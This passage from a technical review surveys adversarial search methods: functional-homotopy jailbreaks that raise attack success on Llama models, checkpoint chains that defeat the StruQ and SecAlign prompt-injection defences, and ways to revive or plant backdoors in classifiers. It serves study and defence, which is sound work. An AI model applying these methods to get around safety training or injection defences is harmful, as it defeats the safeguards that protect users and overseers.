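$$c_1=\min(1,\ A+B+1-C),\qquad c_2=\min(1,\ 1-A+B+C).$$

Its output is $-(c_1+c_2)$. With $A=1$ and $B=C=0$, the second bracket is false and the output is −1. Changing $C$ to 1 makes both brackets true and lowers the output to −2. A puzzle with $k$ brackets has a solution exactly when some input gives an output of $-k$, so a method that always found the lowest output would solve every such puzzle.

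The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular language model is hard to attack. Functional homotopy is still subject to that worst-case limit. The theorem does give a reason to exploit extra structure in the problem, which here is the chain of related models.

Searches usually use token gradients for guidance. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method, uses them to predict which replacement tokens would lower the loss, then tests a sample of the most promising ones. This prediction assumes the loss changes linearly from one token to another. That assumption works well for tiny changes to pixels, but it is less reliable for replacing a token, which is a much larger change.

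Wang and colleagues tested the gradient's predictions on 20 requests. They chose four positions in each input and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position (128,256 tokens for Llama-3 and 32,000 for the other three models). They then compared the gradient's ranking of the tokens with the true ranking, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. The gradient's ranking scored between 0.503 and 0.517, and a random ranking scored about 0.50. The corresponding score for images usually exceeds 0.90.

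The researchers conclude that token gradients offer only a marginal improvement over random selection, but their attack results suggest that this improvement accumulates over many iterations. After 500 iterations on Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests, while the same kind of search with random tokens succeeded on 28%. A GCG iteration takes 85% longer than a random one, but even after 1,000 iterations the random search reached only 37.5%. On Llama-3, where the gap was smaller, the extra time for gradients roughly cancelled out the benefit.

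### What the chain of models gained

The main experiments test jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a request, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply in a compliant way. Wang and colleagues used 200 requests from two public benchmarks and four open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. A separate language model judged whether each reply actually complied.

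The experiments compared functional homotopy with GCG, random token search, and AutoDAN, which evolves a set of handwritten prompts. On Mistral and Vicuna, every method succeeded at least 98% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The table shows success rates on the two harder models after 500 and 1,000 iterations.

| Method | Llama-2, 500 | Llama-2, 1,000 | Llama-3, 500 | Llama-3, 1,000 |
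|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 53.5% | 61.5% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Random token search | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Functional homotopy with random token search | 86.5% | 99.5% | 46.0% | 76.5% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both methods choose tokens the same way and only one uses the weakened models. After 1,000 iterations, the chain had raised success by 62 percentage points on Llama-2 and by 29.5 on Llama-3. Adding the chain to GCG also raised its success rate, to 99% on Llama-2 and 77.5% on Llama-3. The benefit took time to appear on Llama-3, where functional homotopy was barely ahead of GCG after 500 iterations.

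The iteration counts understate how much searching functional homotopy did. Visiting hundreds of checkpoints for every request would be slow, so the researchers used a binary search. They tried the checkpoint halfway back to the original model, then moved closer to the original after a success or further away after a failure. They discarded the input from each failed attempt and didn't count its iterations. The other methods' totals include all their iterations, so the table doesn't compare equal amounts of search.

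Training the weakened models took little time compared with running the attacks. Wang and colleagues did it once per model for the whole set of requests, in about 20 minutes, or 6 seconds per request. Attacking one request for 1,000 iterations took about an hour. They saved only the small set of added weights that changed in training, at 49 MB per checkpoint, so 768 checkpoints would fill about 37 GB.

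### A comparison with equal numbers of steps

A follow-up study, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025), counted the steps more strictly. It examined prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or other data that a model is processing. Two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions. The checkpoints from this training already run from weak to strong, so no model has to be deliberately weakened. The researchers ran GCG on each checkpoint in turn, starting each search from the previous result. They intended this as a test for developers, since outsiders rarely have the checkpoints.

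They then ran a cold-start GCG search on the final model for as many steps as the chain had used for the same request. These are the success rates against SecAlign on 50 requests.

| Model | Cold start, 500 steps | Cold start, as many steps as the chain | Chain of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

With 50 requests, the 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3 are about 6% to 24% for the longer cold search and 76% to 94% for the chain, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was smaller for StruQ, the weaker defence, where the longer cold search reached 50% to 90%, depending on the model, and the chain reached 90% to 100%.

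The chain also raised success from 15% to 80% on 20 requests with varied hidden instructions. When Yang and colleagues replaced GCG with BEAST, a search method that doesn't use gradients, the chain raised success from 0% to 80% on another 20 requests. Together with the results for random token search, this suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on better gradients.

An attacker may not need the real checkpoints. Yang and colleagues blended the weights of the undefended and defended versions of Llama-3 in different proportions to create 51 models. A search along this artificial chain succeeded on 18 of 20 requests, with an average of 1,205 steps. This method still requires both sets of weights, but these are public for some open models.

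### Slope, spacing and width

A search that starts from a weakened model might be steadier for at least three reasons. The weakened model may have a useful slope where the original has a plateau. Small changes between successive models may keep each solution close to the next. Or the successful inputs may fill a region so wide that the search is hard to push out of it. The evidence for these explanations varies considerably.

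In the toy problem, $x=0$ is on a slope at $p=2$ and on a plateau at $p=8$. The equivalent test for a language model would count how many single-token replacements lower the loss from a warm start and from a cold one. Neither group reports this count, but Wang and colleagues show that inputs found on weakened models have a steadily falling loss on the original model, so progress on the weakened models carries over to the original. Yang and colleagues saw something similar inside the defended model, where inputs from successive checkpoints shifted more and more attention from the user's request to the hidden instruction.

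Wang and colleagues also varied how weak the first model was. They took 25 requests on which GCG had failed and the full chain had succeeded, and started the search from an earlier checkpoint, closer to the original model. This succeeded on only 13 requests for Llama-2 and 6 for Llama-3. A weaker starting model seems to help, but the comparison exaggerates the full chain's advantage because it includes only requests on which the full chain had already succeeded.

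The size of the steps between models has been tested most directly. Yang and colleagues attacked 20 requests with chains of different lengths, choosing the checkpoints where training was changing the model most.

| Checkpoints in the chain | Success rate | Average steps per request |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 41 | 90% | 1,764 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
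| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

Success drops sharply once the gaps between checkpoints get too large, as it does in the toy problem. The shorter chains also used fewer steps, which could explain part of the drop, but another result suggests that more steps wouldn't have fixed it. A chain of 19 evenly spaced checkpoints used 4,676 steps on average and succeeded on 65% of requests. The search spent most of its steps on checkpoints from roughly the 10th to the 50th update of the defence training, when the model was changing fastest, and evenly spaced checkpoints are too sparse in that stretch.

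The theory behind the spacing is less solid. Yang and colleagues' heuristic argument assumes that the best input varies continuously as the model changes. But tokens are discrete, so the best input must either stay the same or jump, although the loss of each fixed input does change smoothly. The search can follow these jumps only if each one involves a few token replacements that it can find one at a time, which has to be tested by experiment.

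The best evidence on width comes from backdoors in image classifiers. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines a trigger's effective radius as the smallest change to the trigger area that alters the model's prediction, averaged over many triggered images. In the linear example with three features, setting $x_3=1$ gave $x_0$ a score of 2.5. The weight on $x_3$ is 4, so the score reaches 0 when $x_3$ falls by $2.5/4 = 0.625$. For this input, the radius is therefore 0.625, and any value of $x_3$ above 0.375 works as a trigger.

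A wide radius should make a trigger easier to find by gradient search. Zhu and colleagues measured the radius of ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and compared it with how well Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected each one. Radius accounted for 60% of the variation in detection performance ($r^2=0.60$).

They also deliberately reduced the radius by adding training images that contained a noisy version of the trigger but kept their correct labels. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detection score of Neural Cleanse fell from 80% to 55%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The score also fell for each of the seven backdoors, four detection methods and three datasets in the main comparison. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the extra training images may have changed the models in other ways.

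Their explanation is that a narrow region requires more random starting points, and smaller steps once the search gets close. They support it with a theorem about a search on a one-dimensional loss made of straight segments. The formula can't be right as printed, because it gives negative probabilities after enough steps. The simple model behind it does give a sensible answer, however. If a random start misses the trigger's region with probability $m$, and each step from outside enters the region with probability $q$, then the chance of having found it after $n$ steps is

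$$1-m(1-q)^n.$$

A wider region lowers $m$ and raises $q$, so the search succeeds sooner. The evidence that step size matters is weaker. When Zhu and colleagues cut the step size to a tenth of its usual value, the detection score for the narrowed BadNets trigger stayed at about 55%, so overshooting can't be the whole explanation.

In these experiments, a defender who didn't know the trigger searched from cold starts. For an attacker who starts from a known trigger, a wide radius could mean that the trigger still works, or nearly works, after the model changes a little. This inference is reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test it.

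Steadiness can also mean that a search gives similar results each time it runs. Wang and colleagues describe their method's progress as more uniform, but they are comparing different requests and don't report how much results vary between random seeds. Yang and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect the number of requests, not repeated searches on the same one. The experiments therefore show that the chain succeeds more often, but they don't measure how repeatable its results are.

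### When a warm start misleads

A warm start is useful only if solutions to the easy problem lead towards solutions to the hard one. Suppose the weakened model in the toy problem, at $p=2$, also accepted $x=-2$, and the search ended there. At $p=4$ the gap would then be 6, which is on the plateau. The same chain would have worked from $x=0$, so the extra solution makes the starting point worse.

A planted backdoor can break the path in this way. In the linear example, a search on the backdoored model can succeed by raising $x_3$ alone. The original model ignores $x_3$, so its score stays at −1.5. An attacker who wants to fool an untouched victim model therefore needs a surrogate weakened in a way that preserves the victim's own weaknesses, whereas a new trigger adds a weakness the victim doesn't have. The problem doesn't arise when the victim contains the backdoor.

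The path matters a lot on real models. Yang and colleagues used their chain on SecAlign-defended models to find inputs that worked across many requests, then tried them unchanged on a separately released model with an updated version of the defence. An input found on the closely related Llama-3 succeeded 63.9% of the time, while inputs found on Mistral and Qwen never succeeded. Functional homotopy can also lower the success rate when paired with the wrong search method. When Wang and colleagues added it to AutoDAN, success on Llama-3 fell from 19.5% to 14.5%.

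The search can also overfit to the weakened model. Wang and colleagues initially trained each model to begin its reply with a particular compliant phrase, as the basic version of their method requires. The model tended to produce the phrase with no useful content after it, so the judge rejected the reply even though the loss was low. Training on a broader set of examples reduced this problem, although checkpoints near the original model remained the hardest to attack. Lin and colleagues point to a more general weakness in the standard chain, where information flows only from easy problems to hard ones, so the search can't use later results to correct a poor early solution. They instead train a single network to produce solutions for every level of difficulty at once.

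Finally, an attacker could spend the computing time on more cold starts. In the toy problem with $x$ between 0 and 8, any start from 5 upwards succeeds at $p=8$, so a random start works four times out of nine and the chain is hardly worth building. But if the input consists of 20 such numbers and the loss is the sum of their separate losses, all 20 must start at 5 or above. That happens about once in 11 million tries, while the chain needs at most 160 moves.

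Whether a search gets stuck also depends on the moves it is allowed. If it could replace any one of the 20 numbers with any value from 0 to 8, it would never get stuck, because it could fix the numbers one at a time. Token searches can make this kind of replacement, so when they get stuck, it must be because the effect of one token depends on the others.

Yang and colleagues tried random restarts on the defended Llama-3, and success stayed at 6%. But the search had only 500 steps and restarted only after 250 without progress, so it could restart at most once. The longer cold search was allowed as many steps as the chain but followed the same stopping rule, so a search that got stuck could end early without trying a new starting point. Starting from an input that had already worked on the same model for a different request raised success to 16%, again with 500 steps. The chain averaged about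 3,000 steps on Llama-3, or two and a half hours at three seconds per step. Neither group has tested how many requests random restarts would solve in that time.

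## Can a search that starts from the trigger revive a removed backdoor?

An adversarial search can also start from a backdoor's trigger. In the re-activation attack, Zhu and colleagues (not the group behind *Gradient Shaping*) look for a small change that makes the old trigger work again after a defender has tried to remove the backdoor. The search usually succeeds when the attacker has access to the defended model's parameters. But it also succeeds on many models that never had a backdoor, so a high success rate doesn't show that the old backdoor has come back.

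### The search

Let $r$ be the original trigger, $\Delta$ the change to it, and $x_{r+\Delta}$ an image that carries the changed trigger. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the treated model gives to class $k$. An attacker with white-box access uses PGD to solve

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in T}\Big[-\log p_t(x_{r+\Delta})-\lambda\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne t}\,p_k(x_{r+\Delta})\big)\Big].$$

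The first term is the usual loss for the target class $t$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises confidence in the strongest competing class. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the target has a probability of 0.4. If the two other classes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the second term is 0.69. If they have 0.3 each, it is 0.36, and the target is the most likely class.

The same $\Delta$ has to work for all the images in $T$, even when the trigger varies between images. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the distance from the triggered image, so the total change from the clean image can be much larger than $\epsilon$. The trigger is a better starting point when the backdoor responds to more variants of it. *BELT* (2023) calls these variants "fuzzy triggers" and presents a way to suppress them so that a backdoor can evade defences. Such a backdoor might be harder to revive if a defence did work on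 it.

An attacker who can only query the model for its scores uses a random search instead. The search changes $\Delta$ inside a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. Zhu and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per image. With 1,000 images in $T$, that could total ten million queries, although the attacker can then reuse the resulting $\Delta$ on new images.

In the transfer setting, the attacker needs a $\Delta$ that works on several private models, each treated with a different defence. Zhu and colleagues divided six defences into two groups of three and used the models from each group to attack those in the other.

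### Success rates before and after

The main experiments used ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with seven types of backdoor. Before treatment, the triggers worked on 98.3% of images on average. The table shows the average success rates after each defence treated the models with a small set of clean images.

| Defence | What it does | Original trigger | White-box | Query-only | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
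| Neural Cleanse | reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | fine-tunes the model to match a second, cleaner copy | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | trains against universal perturbations | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | fine-tunes for low loss across nearby parameter values | 4.3% | 96.0% | 75.1% | – |
| SAU | trains against adversarial examples shared with the backdoored model | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
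| FST | resets the last layer and fine-tunes | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

Neural Cleanse probably left four of its seven models unchanged, since the original trigger's success rate on them was identical to two decimal places before and after the defense. The table omits FT-SAM's transfer result because all seven figures for it in the preprint are identical to i-BAU's white-box figures, which looks like a copying error.

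Zhu and colleagues note that transfer attacks on Neural Cleanse and NAD did better than white-box attacks, and warn that attackers could benefit from developing their attacks against stronger defences. But the transfer attacks used an $L_2$ budget of 1 and more triggered images, while the white-box attacks used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate models.

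Some results were also well below the averages. On the i-BAU model with the Input-Aware backdoor, the white-box attack succeeded only 22% of the time. The query-only search could even make the trigger less effective. On the NAD model with the Blend backdoor, success fell from 48% with the original trigger to 14% with the changed one.

The attack also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After a defence called CleanCLIP, the original triggers worked 27% of the time on average. White-box re-activation raised this to 80%, and transfer re-activation raised it to 70%.

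### Telling re-activation from ordinary evasion

The linear example with three features shows what a control has to rule out. Suppose a defender cuts the weight on $x_3$ from 4 to 1. The trigger now raises the score of $x_0$ from −1.5 to only −0.5, so it fails. A search that changes all three features equally must change each by just over 0.125 if it starts from the triggered input, or by 0.375 if it starts from the clean input. On a model that never had a backdoor, the weight on $x_3$ is 0 and the search must change each feature by 0.5 from either starting point.

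With a budget of 0.2, only the search that starts from the trigger on the treated model succeeds, so its success depends on what remains of the backdoor. Every search succeeds with a budget of 0.6, so we can't learn anything about the backdoor from that result.

Zhu and colleagues also ran their search on clean models. The table compares the average success rates.

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean model | White-box, treated model | Query-only, clean model | Query-only, treated model |
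|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

The first row covers the same models as the main results. The white-box search raised the average success rate on treated models from 17% to 94%, but it also reached 85% on models with no backdoor. With the query-only search, the gap between the two groups is three percentage points. That gap disappears without the four models that Neural Cleanse apparently left unchanged, since the other treated models average 56.4%.

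The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the gap is 31 points with white-box access and 27 with queries alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that treated models are more fragile than clean ones, and the averages support this. But part of the gap could come from the treatment itself, since fine-tuning on a small set of images might make any model easier to fool. Attacking clean models after applying the same defences to them would separate the two effects.

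A smaller budget would also make the test more informative. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, success was low at the smallest budgets and approached 100% against every defence as the budget grew, as also happens with ordinary evasion.

The second control keeps the treated model but changes the starting point. In a conference presentation of the work, Zhu and colleagues compared re-activation with a general universal attack, which looks for one perturbation without using the trigger. They report that the search is "easier and faster" from the trigger, but the presentation gives no figures. They also found that, compared with the universal perturbation, the changed trigger withstands random noise better and affects the inside of the model much more like the original trigger does. This similarity is partly a result of the method, because the changed trigger still contains most of the original.

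Starting from the trigger gives the search an advantage unrelated to the backdoor. A bright patch or an overlay already changes the image, and the perturbation budget excludes that change. A search from a random pattern of the same size and shape would show how much this matters. The clean-model test partly checks for this too, because the trigger is just an arbitrary pattern to a clean model.

### How much of the backdoor survives?

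Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the treated models. Their backdoor existence coefficient starts with the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. It then uses a standard similarity score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), to compare how these neurons respond to triggered images in different models. CKA is 1 when two sets of responses are identical. Write $S_l^{\text{treated}}$ and $S_l^{\text{clean}}$ for the similarity of the treated and clean models to the backdoored model at layer $l$. The coefficient averages over $N$ layers:

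$$\text{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l^{\text{treated}}-S_l^{\text{clean}}}{1-S_l^{\text{clean}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the treated model resembles the backdoored model no more than a clean model does, and 1 means the backdoor neurons respond as they did before treatment. If the similarities at a layer are 0.8 for the treated model and 0.4 for the clean one, that layer contributes $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67.

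The coefficient stayed high in many models on which the trigger had almost stopped working, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant. It was especially high for FST, perhaps because FST resets the last layer, which disconnects the backdoor from the output without removing it from earlier layers. For most backdoors, the coefficient correlated strongly with the success of white-box re-activation, although each correlation is based on only six defences.

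The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor survives. A treated model starts from the backdoored model's parameters, while the clean model is trained separately, so some of the extra similarity would remain even if the backdoor were gone. CKA also ignores overall scale, so if a defence cut all the backdoor neurons' responses to a tenth, their similarity score would still be 1.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measuring how quickly a treated model relearns the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. They tested five defences across four backdoors and three datasets, and every defence failed. Even with leading methods, the trigger's success rate recovered by an average of about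 85 percentage points for FST and 82 for ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons.

Clean models did not learn the backdoor from the same fine-tuning, so the few triggered images alone can't explain the recovery. Models also resisted relearning the backdoor after "exact purification", which is fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the trigger's average success rate on these models was 1.3% before retuning and 2.2% after. Defenders can rarely use this method because they don't know the trigger, but it shows that a more lasting removal is possible.

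Min and colleagues then blended the parameters of the backdoored model, $\theta_0$, with those of the treated model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(\tau)=(1-\tau)\,\theta_0+\tau\,\theta_1.$$

With ordinary defences, the trigger's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. After exact purification, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up about 80%. The researchers think ordinary defences stop too soon, at parameters that block the trigger but are still close to the backdoored model.

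### A perturbation that spares clean models

Retuning changes the model, so it is a test for residual backdoors rather than an attack during use. Min and colleagues developed it into an attack during use by training a small network to perturb each image so that the treated model's output matches the retuned model's output on the original image. They call this attack query-based, but the attacker first needs a copy of the treated model, or a substitute for it, to retune.

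The perturbations from their first version of the search also fooled clean models, so they were ordinary adversarial perturbations. They then added a term to the objective that requires an exactly purified model to keep classifying the perturbed images correctly. The new perturbations raised the trigger's success rate on treated CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66 percentage points. They had little effect on clean models, or on treated models when the trigger was absent.

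This selectivity is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than Zhu and colleagues' success rates, because ordinary evasion would normally work without the trigger. But the training objective rewards selectivity, so a search optimized to fool one model but not another might succeed even if neither had ever had a backdoor. Running the search on a pair of clean models would be a useful control. The perturbations also transferred less well than Zhu and colleagues' triggers, succeeding 32% of the time on average when Min and colleagues tried them on models treated by other defences.

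### Stronger ways to remove a backdoor

Adding random noise to every query weakens the query-only search but also greatly reduces clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four defences with the Blend trigger. Noise of up to 0.05 per pixel reduced the attack's success from 73–87% to 57–75%, while clean accuracy fell from around 90% to below 71%.

Min and colleagues instead tried to push the model further from its backdoored state. Their method, Path-Aware Minimization, reconstructs an approximate trigger and trains the model to correctly classify images containing that trigger. At each update, it computes the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger. After retuning, the original trigger's average success rate was between 1% and 7.5% across six combinations of network, dataset and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most about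 two percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by nearly five on Tiny ImageNet. These figures measure resistance to relearning, which doesn't guarantee resistance to a search for a new trigger.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) works with the features just before the final classification. For each class, the method computes the smallest single shift in these features that would move every image in a clean set into that class. An unusually small shift marks the likely target class, and the model is then fine-tuned to keep the correct labels when that shift is present. The method suppressed backdoors better than earlier defences on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. It could also block a changed trigger that produces the same shift, but a re-activation search can look for a trigger that produces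 a different shift.

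## What is gained by optimising the perturbation and the poisoned model together?

A re-activation search has to work with whatever model the defender leaves. An attacker who controls training can also fit the model to the perturbation, as in the alternating optimisation that Pang and colleagues call input-model co-optimisation (IMC). In 2020, they found that small changes to both the input and the model can achieve what would take a much larger change to either one alone. Later tests confirmed that faint triggers work far better when the attacker optimises them together with the model, but found the attack easier to detect and remove than the 2020 results suggested.

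### One objective for the input and the model

Let $\theta_0$ be the clean model and $T$ the set of inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, each with its own target class $t_{x_0}$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta\in F_\delta(\theta_0)}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_0\in T}\ \min_{\|x-x_0\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x,t_{x_0};\theta).$$

This objective combines three aims. Efficacy means that the model assigns each perturbed input to its target class with enough confidence, as indicated by a low loss $\ell$. Fidelity means that the perturbed input still looks like the original, which is enforced by the budget $\epsilon$. Specificity means that the model treats all other inputs as before. To ensure this, the set $F_\delta(\theta_0)$ contains only models whose predictions on those inputs differ from the clean model's by at most $\delta$ on average.

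Some familiar attacks are special cases of the joint optimisation. It reduces to ordinary evasion when $\delta=0$, because the model can't change. With $\epsilon=0$ the inputs can't change, so the attacker has to poison the model. If all inputs share one perturbation and one target class, the result is a backdoor.

Adversarial training also nests one optimisation inside another, but its inner search raises the loss that the training then lowers. In IMC, both levels lower the same loss. Pang and colleagues replace the two limits with penalties, a fidelity loss $\ell_f$ and a specificity loss $\ell_s$:

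$$\min_{x,\theta}\ \ell(x,t;\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_f(x)+\nu\,\ell_s(\theta).$$

The attacker then repeats two steps:

1. Hold the model fixed and move the input towards the target class with PGD.
2. Hold the input fixed and retrain the model on the original data mixed with copies of the perturbed input, labelled as the target class.

The fidelity penalty doesn't depend on the model and the specificity penalty doesn't depend on the input, so each step, which updates either the input or the model, needs only one penalty. Even if every step lowers the total loss, the process may settle on a mediocre pair of input and model. In the experiments, it usually settled within 20 rounds.

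Pang and colleagues also prove that retraining on the best perturbed input moves the parameters in a direction that improves the attack as a whole. The proof assumes the search has found the best input, which PGD only approximates, and ignores the limit on side effects.

### A small perturbation in exchange for fewer side effects

Pang and colleagues tested image classifiers on four datasets: CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, ISIC (skin lesions in seven disease categories), and GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign). The skin lesion model was a 101-layer ResNet and the others were ResNet-18s. They picked 1,000 test images from each dataset, gave each a random target class, and used the remaining test images to measure side effects. Their algorithm handles one target image at a time, so each poisoned model was apparently made for a single image.

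The joint attack was compared with PGD alone and poisoning alone at the same level of confidence in the target class. A fidelity loss of 1 corresponds to the perturbation that PGD alone needs, and a specificity loss of 1 corresponds to the side effects that poisoning alone causes.

On traffic signs, with the required confidence set at 0.9, a perturbation 5% as large as the one required by evasion alone reduced the side effects of poisoning by more than 48%. Conversely, on CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of poisoning's side effects reduced the necessary perturbation by 37%. (The paper prints "specificity" for both quantities here, but the second must be fidelity.) Pang and colleagues call this disproportionate trade-off the leverage effect.

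Optimising the two together often preserved little extra accuracy, because poisoning that targets a single image does little damage on its own. At a confidence of 0.9, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.27 on traffic signs, 1.62 on skin lesions and 3.83 on the ImageNet subset. Halving the side effects on traffic signs therefore preserves little more than a tenth of a point. On such datasets, the smaller perturbation matters more to an attacker.

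### Why the trade can be so uneven

The linear example with two features has no leverage. The input $x_0$ starts 1.5 points short of the boundary. Changing each feature by 0.2 covers 40% of the gap, and shifting the model's constant has to cover the other 60%. The strip of inputs that change class is then 60% as wide as it would be without the perturbation, so if inputs are evenly spread, the side effects fall by exactly 40%.

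A neural network can bend its decision boundary near one input without changing it elsewhere. Pang and colleagues model the bend as a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a ball. In their model, the clean boundary is flat and the target input lies at a distance $h$ from it. Poisoning alone must therefore create a cap of height $h$ to reach the target. Every other input inside the cap also changes class, so the side effects are proportional to the cap's volume $V(h)$.

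Now suppose a perturbation moves the input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary. The bulge then needs a height of only $(1-z)h$. For a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the remaining share of the side effects is

$$\frac{V((1-z)h)}{V(h)}=\frac{\int_0^{\arccos(1-(1-z)h/r)}\sin^d u\,du}{\int_0^{\arccos(1-h/r)}\sin^d u\,du}.$$

A shallow cap, with $h$ much smaller than $r$, gives a simpler formula. By Pythagoras, the radius of its base is $\sqrt{2rh-h^2}$, or roughly $\sqrt{2rh}$. The base has $d-1$ dimensions, so its size is proportional to $h^{(d-1)/2}$. Multiplying by the height gives

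$$V(h)\propto h^{(d+1)/2}.$$

In 50 dimensions the exponent is 25.5. If the perturbation covers 5% of the distance, the remaining share is

$$0.95^{25.5}\approx 0.27.$$

A perturbation of 5% therefore removes 73% of the side effects. Lowering the cap also narrows it in all the other directions, and with so many directions the volume shrinks quickly. Pang and colleagues measure leverage as the saving divided by the cost:

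$$\phi=\frac{1-V((1-z)h)/V(h)}{z}\approx\frac{0.73}{0.05}\approx 14.6.$$

They prove that $\phi$ is greater than 1 for every $z$ between 0 and 1, as long as there is more than one dimension and the cap is smaller than half the ball. Strong leverage in one direction does not in general imply strong leverage in the other, although they state that it does. In the same cap, a perturbation of 1% removes 23% of the side effects, a ratio of about 23. To reach that point from pure evasion, an attacker accepts 77% of poisoning's side effects to avoid 99% of the perturbation, a ratio of only 1.3.

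The geometric model assumes that the clean boundary is flat, that the bulge is part of a sphere with the same radius at any height, that inputs are evenly spread inside the bulge, and that poisoning changes nothing elsewhere. Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so they are unlikely to be evenly spread. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the shallow-cap formula predicts that a 5% perturbation would leave less than $10^{-34}$ of the side effects. The reduction in side effects measured on traffic signs matches a cap in about 25 dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 result matches one in about 4. The model explains why the trade-off can be uneven, but it can't predict how uneven it will be.

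### Do the two changes amplify each other?

Pang and colleagues also fixed the size of the changes to the input and the model, and measured the model's average confidence in the target class. On skin lesions, evasion alone reached about 0.25 with the fidelity loss at 0.2, and poisoning alone reached about 0.4 with the specificity loss at 0.2. The joint attack, with both losses at 0.2, exceeded 0.8. On all four datasets, the joint attack could reach full confidence, while each attack alone stayed below 0.9 even with its loss at 1. They call this the amplification effect.

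The joint attack makes both changes, so it should do better than either alone. Part of the gain may also come from the confidence scale. Suppose the clean model gives the target class a confidence of 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19. If one change alone raises the confidence to 0.25, it multiplies the odds by about 6.3. If the other alone raises it to 0.4, it multiplies them by about 12.7. Making both changes would then raise the odds to about 4.2 to 1, a confidence of 0.81, even if neither change made the other more effective. A result just over 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that the changes reinforce each other. A stricter test would be to compute the perturbation and the poisoned model separately, apply them together, and compare the result with that of the joint attack.

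Pang and colleagues then tried to clean the poisoned models with adversarial training. On the skin lesion dataset, a new PGD attack on the retrained model succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the inputs from the joint attack still succeeded close to 80%. The joint attack also used smaller perturbations on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Largest PGD perturbation | Largest joint-attack perturbation | Ratio |
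|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 15 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

The gap on skin lesions was thirtyfold by the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. There was no gap on traffic signs. Pang and colleagues concluded that adversarial retraining is generally ineffective against IMC, but their later work on backdoor triggers did not support this.

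### Optimising a trigger during training

A perturbation for one image is of limited use, so Pang and colleagues extended the method to backdoors. They started from TrojanNN, an attack that fixes the trigger's shape and position, chooses its colours to activate neurons that clean images rarely use, and then retrains the model. Retraining may shift the model's response to other neurons, leaving the trigger poorly matched to the final model.

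Their version, TrojanNN*, keeps adjusting the trigger as the model changes. A mask $m$ sets how opaque the trigger $r$ is at each pixel, and the attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\ell\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot r,\ t;\ \theta\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1+\nu\,\ell_s(\theta),$$

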